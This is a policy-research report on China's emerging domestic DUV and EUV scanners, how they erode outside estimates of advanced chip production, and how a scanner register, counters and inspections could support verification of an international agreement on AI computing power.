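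*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes Korean specialists who think China's announcements of EUV progress are partly meant to attract funding and weaken support for export controls. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho, said that China had announced an argon fluoride scanner a few years earlier, but that he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Huawei's Richard Yu acknowledged in October that China still relies on DUV.

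### Forecasts for immersion and EUV

The investment bank UBS expects China to produce immersion scanners in high volume within two to five years but doubts it will have EUV within ten, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). In June, the AI Futures Project forecast later dates for immersion.

| Forecaster | Immersion | EUV | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
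| UBS | 2028–2031 | After 2036 | Chinese patents |
| AI Futures Project | 2032–2038 | 2037–2044 | Time ASML and its customers needed |
| Dylan Patel | Fully domestic by 2030 | Pre-commercial by 2030 | His own judgement |

UBS analysts studied patents for light sources and lasers and judged China to be about where ASML was in 2004, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. ASML began mass-producing EUV scanners about 15 years later, and at the same pace China would do so in about 2041. Patents are reasonable evidence of what engineers are working on, but weak evidence of whether a scanner can run for months without breaking down.

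The AI Futures Project used two methods. One starts with the 30 years the whole industry took to get from the first DUV research machine in 1988 to TSMC's commercial 7 nm production in 2018. Adding that to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. Starting instead from the first krypton fluoride scanners, which ASML made in 1991 and SMEE in 2011, gives 2038.

The other method compares individual machines. The project judged Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype similar to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML launched the 7 nm-capable NXT:1980Di eight years later, and TSMC began 7 nm production three years after that. At the same pace, China would reach those points in 2033 and 2036. If the scanners delivered in 2026 already match the NXT:1950i, which the project dates to 2009, both dates would be a year earlier.

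For EUV, the same methods give 2038 to 2044 and 2037 to 2039. All these dates depend heavily on one company's history. China could be faster because it knows which approaches worked for ASML, has hired some of its former engineers and can take ASML's DUV machines apart. It could also use AI to write software and run simulations. But its suppliers are less experienced than ASML's were, and its chipmakers have preferred ASML's machines whenever they could get them.

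UBS and the AI Futures Project disagree partly because they are forecasting different milestones. UBS forecasts volume production of immersion scanners, while the project forecasts their large-scale commercial use at 7 nm. UBS's range seems plausible for 28 nm work. SMEE has sold only I-line and dry machines, which gives little reason to expect 7 nm much sooner than the project does. However, Chinese fabs that can't buy ASML's scanners may accept machines that TSMC would have rejected. Patel's date for fully domestic DUV scanners looks optimistic, because it requires replacing the lenses, lasers and Japanese components within about four years.

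Monitoring becomes harder before any of these milestones. A scanner that is too slow to compete with ASML's can still expose wafers.

### The records that disappear

Shipment records disappear first. When ASML sells a controlled scanner to China, it needs a Dutch licence, and the sale goes through customs and appears in the company's accounts. Aishengna can send a scanner across Shanghai to SMIC without leaving any of these records.

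The number can't be inferred from imports either. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 14% in the second, but domestic scanners may not be the reason. Export controls also reduced sales, and Techzine reports that CXMT and YMTC had already bought enough ASML machines for several years of expansion.

Outsiders also lose the information from installation, because only the maker and the fab know where a domestic scanner is installed and how it performed in its acceptance test. This is a bigger loss than it would be for an ASML model, because ASML publishes specifications that an analyst can use instead.

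Foreign parts orders will disappear more slowly. As long as a domestic scanner uses a laser from Gigaphoton or Cymer, it will need replacement chambers, though intermediaries may conceal which fab receives them. The orders will end one component at a time as local parts replace foreign ones. This has already happened with other chipmaking machines. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, developed wafer holders to replace worn ones in etching machines from the American company Lam Research, according to a Reuters report carried by GDN Online.

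Shared stockpiles weaken the evidence further. KrASIA reported in 2020 that SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers had set up a central warehouse for spare parts. A delivery there doesn't even show which company will use the part.

Foreign companies would receive no telemetry from the scanner itself. Aishengna, or perhaps Huawei, could collect the same kinds of wafer counts and fault logs that ASML collects from its machines. The Chinese government might therefore learn more about the country's chip production while other governments learn less.

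### Why a count of imported scanners explains less

The imported fleet of about 350 immersion scanners remains countable because past sales don't change. Analysts can adjust that number for retirements and new imports, but it no longer covers the whole fleet:

total passes = (imported scanners × passes per imported scanner) + (domestic scanners × passes per domestic scanner)

Until 2025, the second part was close to zero. Now outsiders know neither of its two numbers.

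A domestic scanner can raise output of advanced chips without printing any of their layers. Suppose SMIC moves its 28 nm wafers from an ASML scanner to a domestic one. Each pass the domestic scanner takes over frees the ASML scanner for a pass on 7 nm wafers. The domestic scanner's poor overlay doesn't matter as long as it is good enough for 28 nm.

This exchange is easiest when mature and advanced production are close together. SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC buildings, connected by a bridge for wafers, that it considers effectively one fab. The United States restricts one building because it makes advanced logic, but the other can import equipment for mature chips.

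### An example with 25 unrecorded scanners

If Aishengna meets its reported targets, it will have delivered 25 scanners by the end of 2027. The table shows how many advanced wafers those scanners could support if all their passes either went to advanced production or freed imported scanners for it.

| Input | Equal to the cautious ASML case | Discounted | Barely reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per hour | 165 | 80 | 40 |
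| Availability | 95% | 60% | 40% |
| Utilisation | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Passes per month, 25 scanners | 2.29 million | 0.70 million | 0.23 million |
| Advanced wafers per month, at 60 to 40 passes each | 38,000–57,000 | 12,000–18,000 | 4,000–6,000 |

The first column uses the cautious inputs from the estimate of China's imported scanners. The other two use assumed inputs, since nobody has published measurements. The middle column seems the most reasonable for 2028. Its 60% availability is below the 75% that ASML's EUV scanners averaged in 2019, when they were already in commercial use.

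At 50 passes per wafer, the discounted scanners could support about 14,000 advanced wafers a month. China's advanced output in early 2026 was probably 20,000 to 45,000 wafers a month, so the new scanners could add 31% to 70%. The same 14,000 would be only 18% of the 80,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis expects SMIC alone to reach in 2027.

The 25 domestic scanners would make up 7% of China's immersion fleet and, because they are slow, only about 2% of its passes. Their effect on advanced output depends on where fabs use them. The 350 imported scanners could process about 640,000 advanced wafers a month if used for nothing else, and current advanced output takes only 3–7% of that capacity. If fabs devoted the same share of the domestic scanners' capacity to advanced wafers, without shifting any imported scanners, advanced output would rise by only 400 to 1,000 wafers a month.

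Estimates for individual fabs would become less accurate first. With 15 imported ASML scanners, SMIC's first 7 nm fab could make about 27,500 wafers a month if each wafer needs 50 passes through a scanner. Ten domestic scanners, each assumed to process fewer wafers than an imported one, would add 5,600. An analyst who counted only the imported scanners would therefore underestimate capacity by about a sixth.

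For the country as a whole, the larger uncertainty for several years will still be how many imported scanners are used for mature chips and how many for advanced ones. Domestic scanners will matter more if China tries to add another 500,000 advanced wafers a month by 2030. That would take 220 to 330 imported scanners at the cautious speed, or about 720 to 1,080 domestic ones at their discounted output. Aishengna would have to make far more than 20 scanners a year, or much better ones.

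### What other evidence would remain

Several kinds of evidence don't depend on ASML. Some would become less useful as Chinese suppliers improve, but those that come from measuring the chips or the buildings would remain useful. The delays in the table are estimates.

| Evidence | What it measures | Typical delay | Would domestic supply remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported coating machines | New scanners, roughly | Months before or after the scanner arrives | Yes, as local machines improve |
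| Imported lasers and chambers | New scanners, then their activity | One to several months | Yes |
| Imported optics | Possible scanner production | Unknown for second-hand sales | Yes, and legal trade is already absent |
| Imported photoresist | Wafer passes | One to several months | Yes, but probably later |
| Chip teardowns | Node and design | Six months to a year | No |
| Satellite images | New buildings and fab expansion | Days to weeks | No |
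| Power use | Activity of a whole fab | Days to months, if available | No |
| Filings, procurement and hiring | Companies, plans and some specifications | Days to a year | No, but secrecy could |
| AI chips in data centres | Finished computing power | Nine months or more | No |

### Imports of components and photoresist

Makers of chipmaking machines often buy the specialised components they need from other companies, CSET explains. For a scanner, the most useful related import to watch may be a separate machine called a coater track, which spreads photoresist on each wafer before exposure and develops the pattern afterwards. Fabs have to match the track to the scanner, so they usually buy the two together. Tokyo Electron had 89% of the world market for coater tracks in 2022, Tom's Hardware reports.

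Analysts could estimate the number of domestic scanners by comparing how many tracks and imported scanners Chinese fabs receive. If fabs received 110 tracks suitable for immersion in a year but only 90 imported immersion scanners, up to 20 of the tracks might serve domestic scanners, though the extra tracks could also be spares or replacements. Customs data alone probably couldn't identify the right tracks, so analysts would need Tokyo Electron's sales records. The method would stop working as Kingsemi, a Chinese supplier whose tracks have reached the 28 nm class, improved its products.

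Lasers are similarly useful because each DUV scanner needs one. Cymer, Gigaphoton and Coherent have more than 80% of the argon fluoride laser market. Later orders for laser chambers would give a rough measure of how much the scanners are used. This evidence could disappear sooner, because SMEE said in 2026 that its 28 nm immersion scanner, with a laser from Beijing RSLaser, was in the last stage of customer testing. But Tom's Hardware describes RSLaser's known 193 nm laser as a prototype for 90 nm and 65 nm machines, so it may not yet be an adequate substitute.

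Optics are already of little use as evidence. If Yuliangsheng buys second-hand Zeiss lenses inside China, customs officials never see the sale. Huawei's investment company Habo has also put money into Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which makes high-precision optics.

Photoresist use shows how much a fab's scanners are used rather than how many it has, because every pass needs resist, whoever made the machine. Chinese companies make very little immersion resist, and it keeps for months rather than years, so it is hard to stockpile for long. Assuming each pass uses one millilitre, the 25 discounted scanners would need about 8.4 tonnes a year, and all 350 imported scanners at the cautious speed would need about 384 tonnes.

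A domestic supplier could therefore cover the small new fleet long before it could supply the whole country. Nata Opto-electronic, a Chinese chemicals company, has a 50-tonne argon fluoride resist line, nominally six times what the 25 scanners need. It has sold little so far, and the chairman of another supplier, Xuzhou B&C, expects mass production of China's core advanced resists to take five years. Until then, Japanese sales data could help detect a large rise in Chinese immersion activity, but could not distinguish 28 nm wafers from 7 nm ones.

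Indirect trade makes all the import data less reliable. KrASIA reports that American chipmaking equipment has reached China through Southeast Asia, and that European and Japanese suppliers can replace many of the US parts that restricted Chinese toolmakers can't buy. An analyst looking only at direct American exports to China would mistake a change of route or supplier for a fall in production.

### Teardowns

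In a teardown, engineers take a chip that anyone can buy, remove its layers, and measure its transistors and wiring under a microscope. TechInsights used this method to establish that SMIC made Huawei's Kirin 9030 on its N+3 process with deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. A teardown provides strong evidence that a process works, but engineers can't tell from one chip how many wafers the fab made or which company's scanner it used.

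Because wafers can take up to six months to process, a teardown usually reveals how chips were being made at least half a year earlier. It also reveals little about yield. TechInsights based its warning about low yields for AI chips on the size of those chips and the newness of the process, not on measurements of the Kirin 9030.

Analysts could still tear down chips made on domestic scanners as long as the chips remained on sale. Phone processors are easy to get, but China could keep its newest AI chips inside government data centres. A teardown might be the first public sign that a Chinese EUV scanner was being used in production, since much finer wiring with fewer multi-patterning marks would be hard to explain otherwise.

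### Satellite images and power use

Satellite images show when a company builds or extends a fab, often before production starts. They can also show connections between buildings, such as SMIC's wafer bridge. They can't show which machines are inside or how many wafers a fab makes, and a fab can replace imported scanners with domestic ones without any change visible from above.

Power use is a rough guide to whether a large fab is operating, if an analyst can get meter readings or estimate the fab's cooling from thermal images, but it doesn't help find a few scanners. Assuming each domestic machine uses 150 kilowatts, all 25 would use less than 4 megawatts. A large fab might use 100 megawatts, and weather or other equipment could easily change that by 4 megawatts.

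### Filings, procurement and hiring

Aishengna has no website and has published nothing about its operations, but Reuters used company records to establish that it was founded in August 2023, has 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) in registered capital and belongs to two state shareholders. Corporate and recruitment records also showed that it shares an address with Yuliangsheng.

Procurement notices can correct rumours about a machine. In December 2025, the Chinese government announced a contract for an SMEE scanner. The model number prompted speculation that it was a 28 nm machine, but the specifications pointed to a krypton fluoride scanner with 110 nm resolution and 15 nm overlay. Such notices can appear before delivery, while annual accounts may arrive more than a year later.

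Industry statistics are broader but less precise. Tom's Hardware reports that domestic suppliers won 35% of Chinese fabs' equipment spending in 2025, but only 18% of lithography spending, mostly for older chips and packaging. China now requires new fab capacity to use at least 50% domestic equipment, so these shares should rise. However, a share of spending doesn't show how many scanners were bought, especially when prices are secret.

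More domestic production could create more of this evidence, because more Chinese suppliers would publish accounts and recruit engineers. Castech, the optical materials company that spun off Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, is already listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange. But China might restrict access to this evidence. The AI Futures Project found that one Chinese source on Yuliangsheng's founding date would not open from abroad.

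### Chips in data centres

Counting AI chips in data centres comes closest to measuring the computing power that scanner estimates are meant to predict. Makers' sales figures give a partial count. CSIS reports that Alibaba had delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E chips and that at least nine Chinese companies had passed 10,000 AI chips in shipments or orders. Orders may never become shipments, so the two shouldn't be added.

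At this stage, the 25 discounted scanners could support production of about 2.5 million AI dies a year, assuming 14,000 wafers a month and 15 good dies per wafer. That would be enough for 1.26 million two-die processors, compared with the roughly 800,000 AI chips Huawei shipped in 2025. If each processor used 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, together they would draw 1.9 gigawatts. Data centres on that scale would be difficult to hide from satellites, though scarce memory would probably prevent China from making that many processors.

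The evidence would arrive late, because wafer processing takes months and the chips must then be packaged, delivered and installed. Analysts would also have to separate chips made in China from imports, including the 2.9 million Ascend dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC.

Even a perfect count of AI chips wouldn't reveal the number of domestic scanners. The imported fleet could already support far more advanced wafers than China makes, so an increase might come from new domestic scanners or from moving imported ones to advanced work. The difference may not matter for estimating how many AI chips China has, but it matters for predicting next year's output. Converting ASML scanners would leave less spare capacity, while a growing domestic supply could keep adding more.

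## Using vendor records in an international agreement on computing power

An agreement to limit AI computing power would have to cover new chips as well as those already in data centres. If a country could make chips in secret, even a perfect list of existing ones would soon be out of date. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) splits the task into finding existing chips, bringing new ones under control and checking what monitored chips do. Scanner records are relevant mainly to new chips.

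The other members would want to know where a country can make advanced chips, how many it could make, how many it does make and where they go. Scanner records are better evidence of location and capacity than of output, and they don't show where the finished chips go.

### What existing proposals say about fabs

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI. By their count, six would track chip production, three would inspect fabs and two would restrict exports of fab equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls for both inspections and export restrictions, but their table lists it only under inspections and so shows no proposal with both.

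Scher and Thiergart wrote their report, reissued in June 2025, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. They propose that companies register their main production sites with a central verifier and document every transfer of components, so that each chip has a chain of custody from the fab to the data centre. Inspectors would use cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits to check that a fab has its declared capacity and makes nothing unauthorised. Scher and Thiergart think this is practical because fewer than 20 facilities make cutting-edge AI chips.

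They rate fab inspections as highly feasible within a year, meaning that they know of no major technical obstacle. They give tracking supplies "from raw materials to EUV machines" only a medium rating and a timeline of one to three years. Both ratings assume political will on the scale of the US response to the 9/11 attacks, and the authors have low confidence in most of their ratings. They may rate tracking lower than inspections because the tracking category is very broad, and they doubt that raw materials are worth including. A register of scanners alone would be much simpler. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers equipment restrictions and fab monitoring already possible.

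MIRI researchers later drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition's technical body would monitor the production of memory and logic chips, their testing, packaging and assembly, and key inputs such as EUV scanners. Any site it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, could also cap annual production.

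The draft restricts chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips. Members could normally sell each other AI chips, but they would need the consensus of the Executive Council to transfer the equipment that makes them. The stated reason is that chips last a few years while equipment can produce them for much longer, so a country might join, build up its fabs and then leave.

It is unclear which scanners this rule covers. The draft lets members freely trade equipment for advanced chips that are not for AI, but TSMC prints phone and AI chips on the same scanners. If the rule covered every EUV scanner, the United States and China could each veto any of the roughly 65 that ASML can build in a year. If it covered only scanners that a buyer declares for AI, a chipmaker could buy one for phone chips and switch it to AI chips later. The draft leaves the definitions to an annex, which would have to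 settle this.

Other proposals deal with the machines more directly. In an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker sketches an agreement under which states declare their AI chips and the machines that make them. Instruments on the machines, or on their power supply, would help detect under-reported production. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues suggest that inspectors could use the number of lithography machines in a fab to estimate its maximum output. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a register of critical chipmaking equipment, with declarations and audits, and another of chipmakers' production volumes.

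### How a scanner register would work

The register should cover immersion scanners as well as EUV scanners, because multi-patterning makes both useful for advanced chips, as AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) points out. Members would declare each machine's serial number, model, upgrades, owner, site and intended use. They should treat connected buildings, such as SMIC's two linked fabs, as one site.

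Under the MIRI draft's rules for AI chips, members would submit their first register within 120 days, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving a chip. The table applies the same approach to scanners and adds checks on their use.

| Step | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declared register | Contradictions, such as more wafers than the declared scanners could print | Machines that a member leaves out |
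| Check against vendors' shipments | An imported scanner missing from the register | Domestic machines and scanners rebuilt from parts |
| Notice of moves and retirements | A machine at the wrong site, or a retired one with no proof of disposal | A switch from 28 nm to 7 nm in the same building |
| Sampled wafer or pulse counters | A supposedly idle scanner in heavy use | Which chips the scanner printed |
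| Comparison with declared wafer output | Scanner passes that the declared wafers can't explain | A different mix of wafers that takes the same number of passes |

The check against shipments is simple arithmetic:

expected scanners = deliveries + arrivals from other countries − departures − confirmed retirements

ASML's figures for spring 2026 imply that members' declarations should have added up to 314 working EUV scanners, with disposal records for another 26. Any gap between the members' records and ASML's figures would be easy to investigate.

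Even a small undercount of immersion scanners could hide substantial production of advanced chips. If China declared 340 of its roughly 350 imported scanners, the missing ten would be 3% of the fleet. At the conservative speed assumed earlier, those ten could process 15,000 to 23,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, about as much as the lowest estimate of China's advanced output in early 2026. Public totals are too rough to reveal such a gap, so the verifier would need serial numbers from ASML and Nikon.

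A scanner register would also need to track retired machines. The MIRI draft counts a broken or surplus AI chip as working until the technical body certifies its destruction. The register could apply the same rule to scanners, and also to their lenses and light sources, because China's EUV prototype reportedly contains parts from older ASML machines.

### Sampling the counters

Inspectors could read a random sample of the counters instead of all of them. Suppose a country has 350 scanners and has tampered with the counters on ten. If inspectors can recognise a false reading, a sample of 50 scanners has a 79% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a sample of 100 has a 97% chance. If only three counters are false, a sample of 50 has a 37% chance of including at least one. Together, those three scanners could process 4,600 to 6,900 advanced wafers a month.

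Sampling is good at detecting widespread cheating but could miss a small programme. Comparing wafer counts with laser pulse counts would help detect one. The counters could be alterable as long as they reveal tampering. Ansari argues that hardware for verifying treaties should work this way, like the seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts on nuclear material.

### Comparing passes with wafers

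Even accurate counters can't distinguish mature from advanced production on their own. Suppose a fab declares 100,000 wafers a month at 28 nm, each with ten immersion passes, and its counters show the expected 1 million passes. They would show the same total if the fab were instead making 60,000 wafers at 28 nm and 8,000 at 7 nm, with 50 passes for each 7 nm wafer.

The number of blank wafers the fab uses would expose the difference, since it would need only 68,000 instead of 100,000. With both totals, inspectors could calculate the number of advanced wafers:

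advanced wafers = (total passes − 10 × total wafers) ÷ (50 − 10)

This gives (1,000,000 − 680,000) ÷ 40, or 8,000 advanced wafers. The result depends heavily on the assumed pass counts. With the same totals, it would be about 4,800 if the 28 nm wafers needed 12 passes each, and about 10,900 if they needed eight.

Baker suggests monitoring fabs' purchases of materials, which would include blank wafers. A fab could defeat a check on purchases alone by buying 32,000 wafers a month that it didn't need. At roughly $100 each, these would cost about $3 million a month, which is little for a government determined to cheat, so inspectors would have to count wafers as they enter or leave the production line.

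### Trade secrets and the vendor's interests

To use this method, inspectors need to know how many passes each process requires, and chipmakers keep that secret. Competitors who had both pass counts and wafer totals could tell how complex a process is and how busy the fab is. A sudden change might also indicate that a customer had launched a product or moved its orders elsewhere.

One solution is to keep the detailed logs at the fab. The MIRI draft already forbids inspectors to remove data from sites where they review AI training, and the same rule could apply to scanner logs. The fab could also give the verifier a cryptographic hash of each month's log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the log. Inspectors would later choose a few months at random and read only those logs at the fab. A matching hash would prove that nobody had edited the log since the fab hashed it,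 but not that the log was accurate, so inspectors would still need independent counters.

ASML has commercial reasons both to support and to oppose such a system. Monitored trade with China would be better for it than the ban on sales and servicing that Congress is considering. But a cap on chip production would reduce demand for its machines, and it could lose a customer by reporting a violation. If a treaty required every scanner maker to report violations, customers at least couldn't avoid reporting by changing supplier.

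ASML shouldn't be the only source of evidence, because it would profit from some violations. The Japanese laser maker Gigaphoton could provide an independent check on the scanners that use its lasers, but Cymer couldn't, because ASML owns it. Inspectors could also read a sample of the counters directly.

### Dutch, American and Chinese law

The Dutch government could require reports as a condition of ASML's export licences, but those reports would not cover every machine. Intel's fab in Ireland and the research centre imec in Belgium are inside the European Union, so deliveries there are not exports. A scanner that ASML delivered years ago might not need a new licence until it needs parts or service. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* notes that the Netherlands may never publish some changes in how it reviews applications. Treaty partners would want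 published rules that a later government couldn't quietly change, so the Netherlands would probably need a specific law.

The United States would also need a law to implement the agreement. Scher and colleagues point to the 1998 act that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies. A similar act could require Cymer, Intel and Micron to report to an international body, and could protect the information they submit.

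The original MATCH Act's restrictions on servicing might stop ASML from installing or calibrating a counter at SMIC, so Congress would have to exempt verification work.

China's 2021 Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval. A treaty could provide that approval, but a private arrangement between ASML and a Chinese fab could not.

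### China's distrust and equal treatment

China has reason to distrust scanner data from ASML. The company has given sales data to a US congressional committee and can reportedly disable some machines remotely. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that embedded telemetry could lead foreign buyers to look for other suppliers, and cites the controversy over Nvidia's H20 chip in China.

A small, separate sensor that counts wafers or laser pulses would reduce the need to trust ASML. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests monitoring AI data centres with devices that both sides have examined, and the sensor could work the same way. American and Chinese engineers would inspect its design, take random units apart and seal the rest onto scanners. Both governments would receive the same readings at the same time.

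China would also expect other countries to accept the same checks. A register of EUV scanners would put almost all the burden on Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, since China has no known production EUV scanners, while a register of Chinese immersion scanners would put the burden on China. A register of both types in every country would be fairer and more complete.

*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends keeping chipmaking equipment out of jurisdictions that are unlikely to comply with future verification. This would leave fewer fabs to monitor. But China would probably see it as a way to make its disadvantage permanent, and might refuse to join an agreement on those terms.

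Taiwan is the most difficult case. It has roughly half the world's EUV scanners, but China does not recognise it as a state and would object to its signing as one. Taiwan would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors at TSMC. The IAEA already inspects nuclear facilities in Taiwan, although Taiwan is not a member, so a neutral agency could perhaps do the same for fabs. TSMC would still be giving more sensitive information than SMIC, because its processes are more advanced.

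### What Chinese toolmakers would have to declare

Each unrecorded scanner made in China would make the register less complete. Aishengna, Yuliangsheng and SMEE would have to declare every immersion scanner when they finished it, giving its serial number, customer and delivery date. They would also have to declare prototypes, since these can print wafers too. Fitting the counters before delivery would be easier than adding them at the fab.

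Inspectors would need a way to check these declarations at the factory. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could watch the gates of certain missile plants and weigh, and sometimes x-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Similar checks could count scanners leaving an assembly hall without revealing how the company builds them, but would miss any scanners built in a secret second hall.

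Counting parts provides another check. Every scanner needs a projection lens, so the number of lenses that toolmakers buy or make should match the number in finished scanners, spares and scrap. Registering lenses separately would also help if Yuliangsheng builds new scanners around second-hand lenses. China would have to include its optics and laser suppliers, which would make the agreement much more intrusive.

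Nuclear inspections have a better record at declared sites than at secret ones. Baker found no case of a state diverting a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under full IAEA safeguards. Intelligence agencies provided the main leads in three of the four states where the IAEA investigated undeclared facilities. Members would therefore need their own intelligence on Chinese toolmakers and the right to demand short-notice inspections of suspicious sites.

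Inspections would be much easier if an agreement began early. China probably had no more than 20 domestic immersion scanners at the end of 2026, and inspectors could visit every one. If China had several hundred before an agreement began, inspectors would have to reconstruct years of deliveries from company records. The same duties should apply to ASML, Nikon and Canon, since China would have no reason to open its factories if foreign ones stayed closed.

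### Lithography, memory or packaging

An agreement could instead focus on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or on advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory into one unit. The table compares the three stages, though its judgements on substitution are rough.

| Test | Lithography | HBM | Advanced packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Fewer than 20 fabs for cutting-edge AI chips; more once immersion counts | Three main producers, each with several sites, plus emerging Chinese ones | Mostly TSMC's plants, plus those of other packaging companies |
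| Closeness to AI chips | Low, because the same scanners print phone chips and ordinary memory | High, because most HBM goes into AI processors | Very high, because finished AI processors leave the plant |
| Difficulty of substitution | Very high for EUV, lower for immersion | High, but falling in China | Moderate |

Chip fabrication, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) production and packaging are all concentrated enough to monitor. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, counts fewer than two dozen facilities able to make chips at 14 nm or below. Koopmanschap and Barten name SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as the only HBM producers, and TSMC as the dominant packager, with no rival of comparable scale or yield. However, they count companies rather than the sites inspectors would have to visit. Their list of HBM producers also predates the HBM that Huawei was shipping by November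 2026, which came from an unnamed manufacturer.

Packaging is the best stage for counting AI chips. Inspectors there could count finished processors without having to guess the number of scanner passes or the yield. They could record each processor's serial number and start its chain of custody. They could also check samples for any security features the agreement required, though *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single technique gives enough protection against tampering during manufacture.

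A company can avoid inspections at a packaging plant by sending unpackaged dies elsewhere. Huawei obtained 2.9 million dies from TSMC, and SemiAnalysis reports that Bitmain and Sophgo acted as intermediaries for thousands of leading-edge wafers. If a Chinese plant packaged those dies, inspectors at TSMC's packaging plants would not have seen the finished processors. An agreement that relied on packaging inspections would therefore also have to track every wafer of AI dies that left a fab.

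HBM shipments provide an independent check on the packaging count. Suppose memory makers ship 8 million stacks in a year and each processor uses eight. Packaging plants should then finish about 1 million processors. If they declare only 800,000, the remaining 1.6 million stacks should be in storage or scrap. Otherwise, someone may have built up to 200,000 undeclared processors. This check would be especially useful in China as long as memory is scarcer there than processor dies. But designers can build AI chips without HBM, and a strict limit on HBM would encourage that.

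Lithography gives the earliest warning because a chipmaker has to install a scanner and bring its process into production, which may take a year or more, before the first finished processor reaches a packaging plant. Scanners are also the best basis for limiting what a country could produce if it left the agreement, because it could build packaging lines much sooner than an EUV scanner.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect controls on fabs to weaken if dangerous AI systems come to need less computing power, because smaller and simpler fabs would then matter. To offset this, they suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips. The scanner register might then have to include dry machines.

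Negotiators who could monitor only one stage should choose packaging if they want to limit how many AI chips members make each year, or lithography if their main fear is that a member will build up its fabs and then withdraw. HBM is more useful as a check on declared chip production than as the only stage to monitor, because a count of memory stacks doesn't show how many processors a company has finished or how quickly it could expand.
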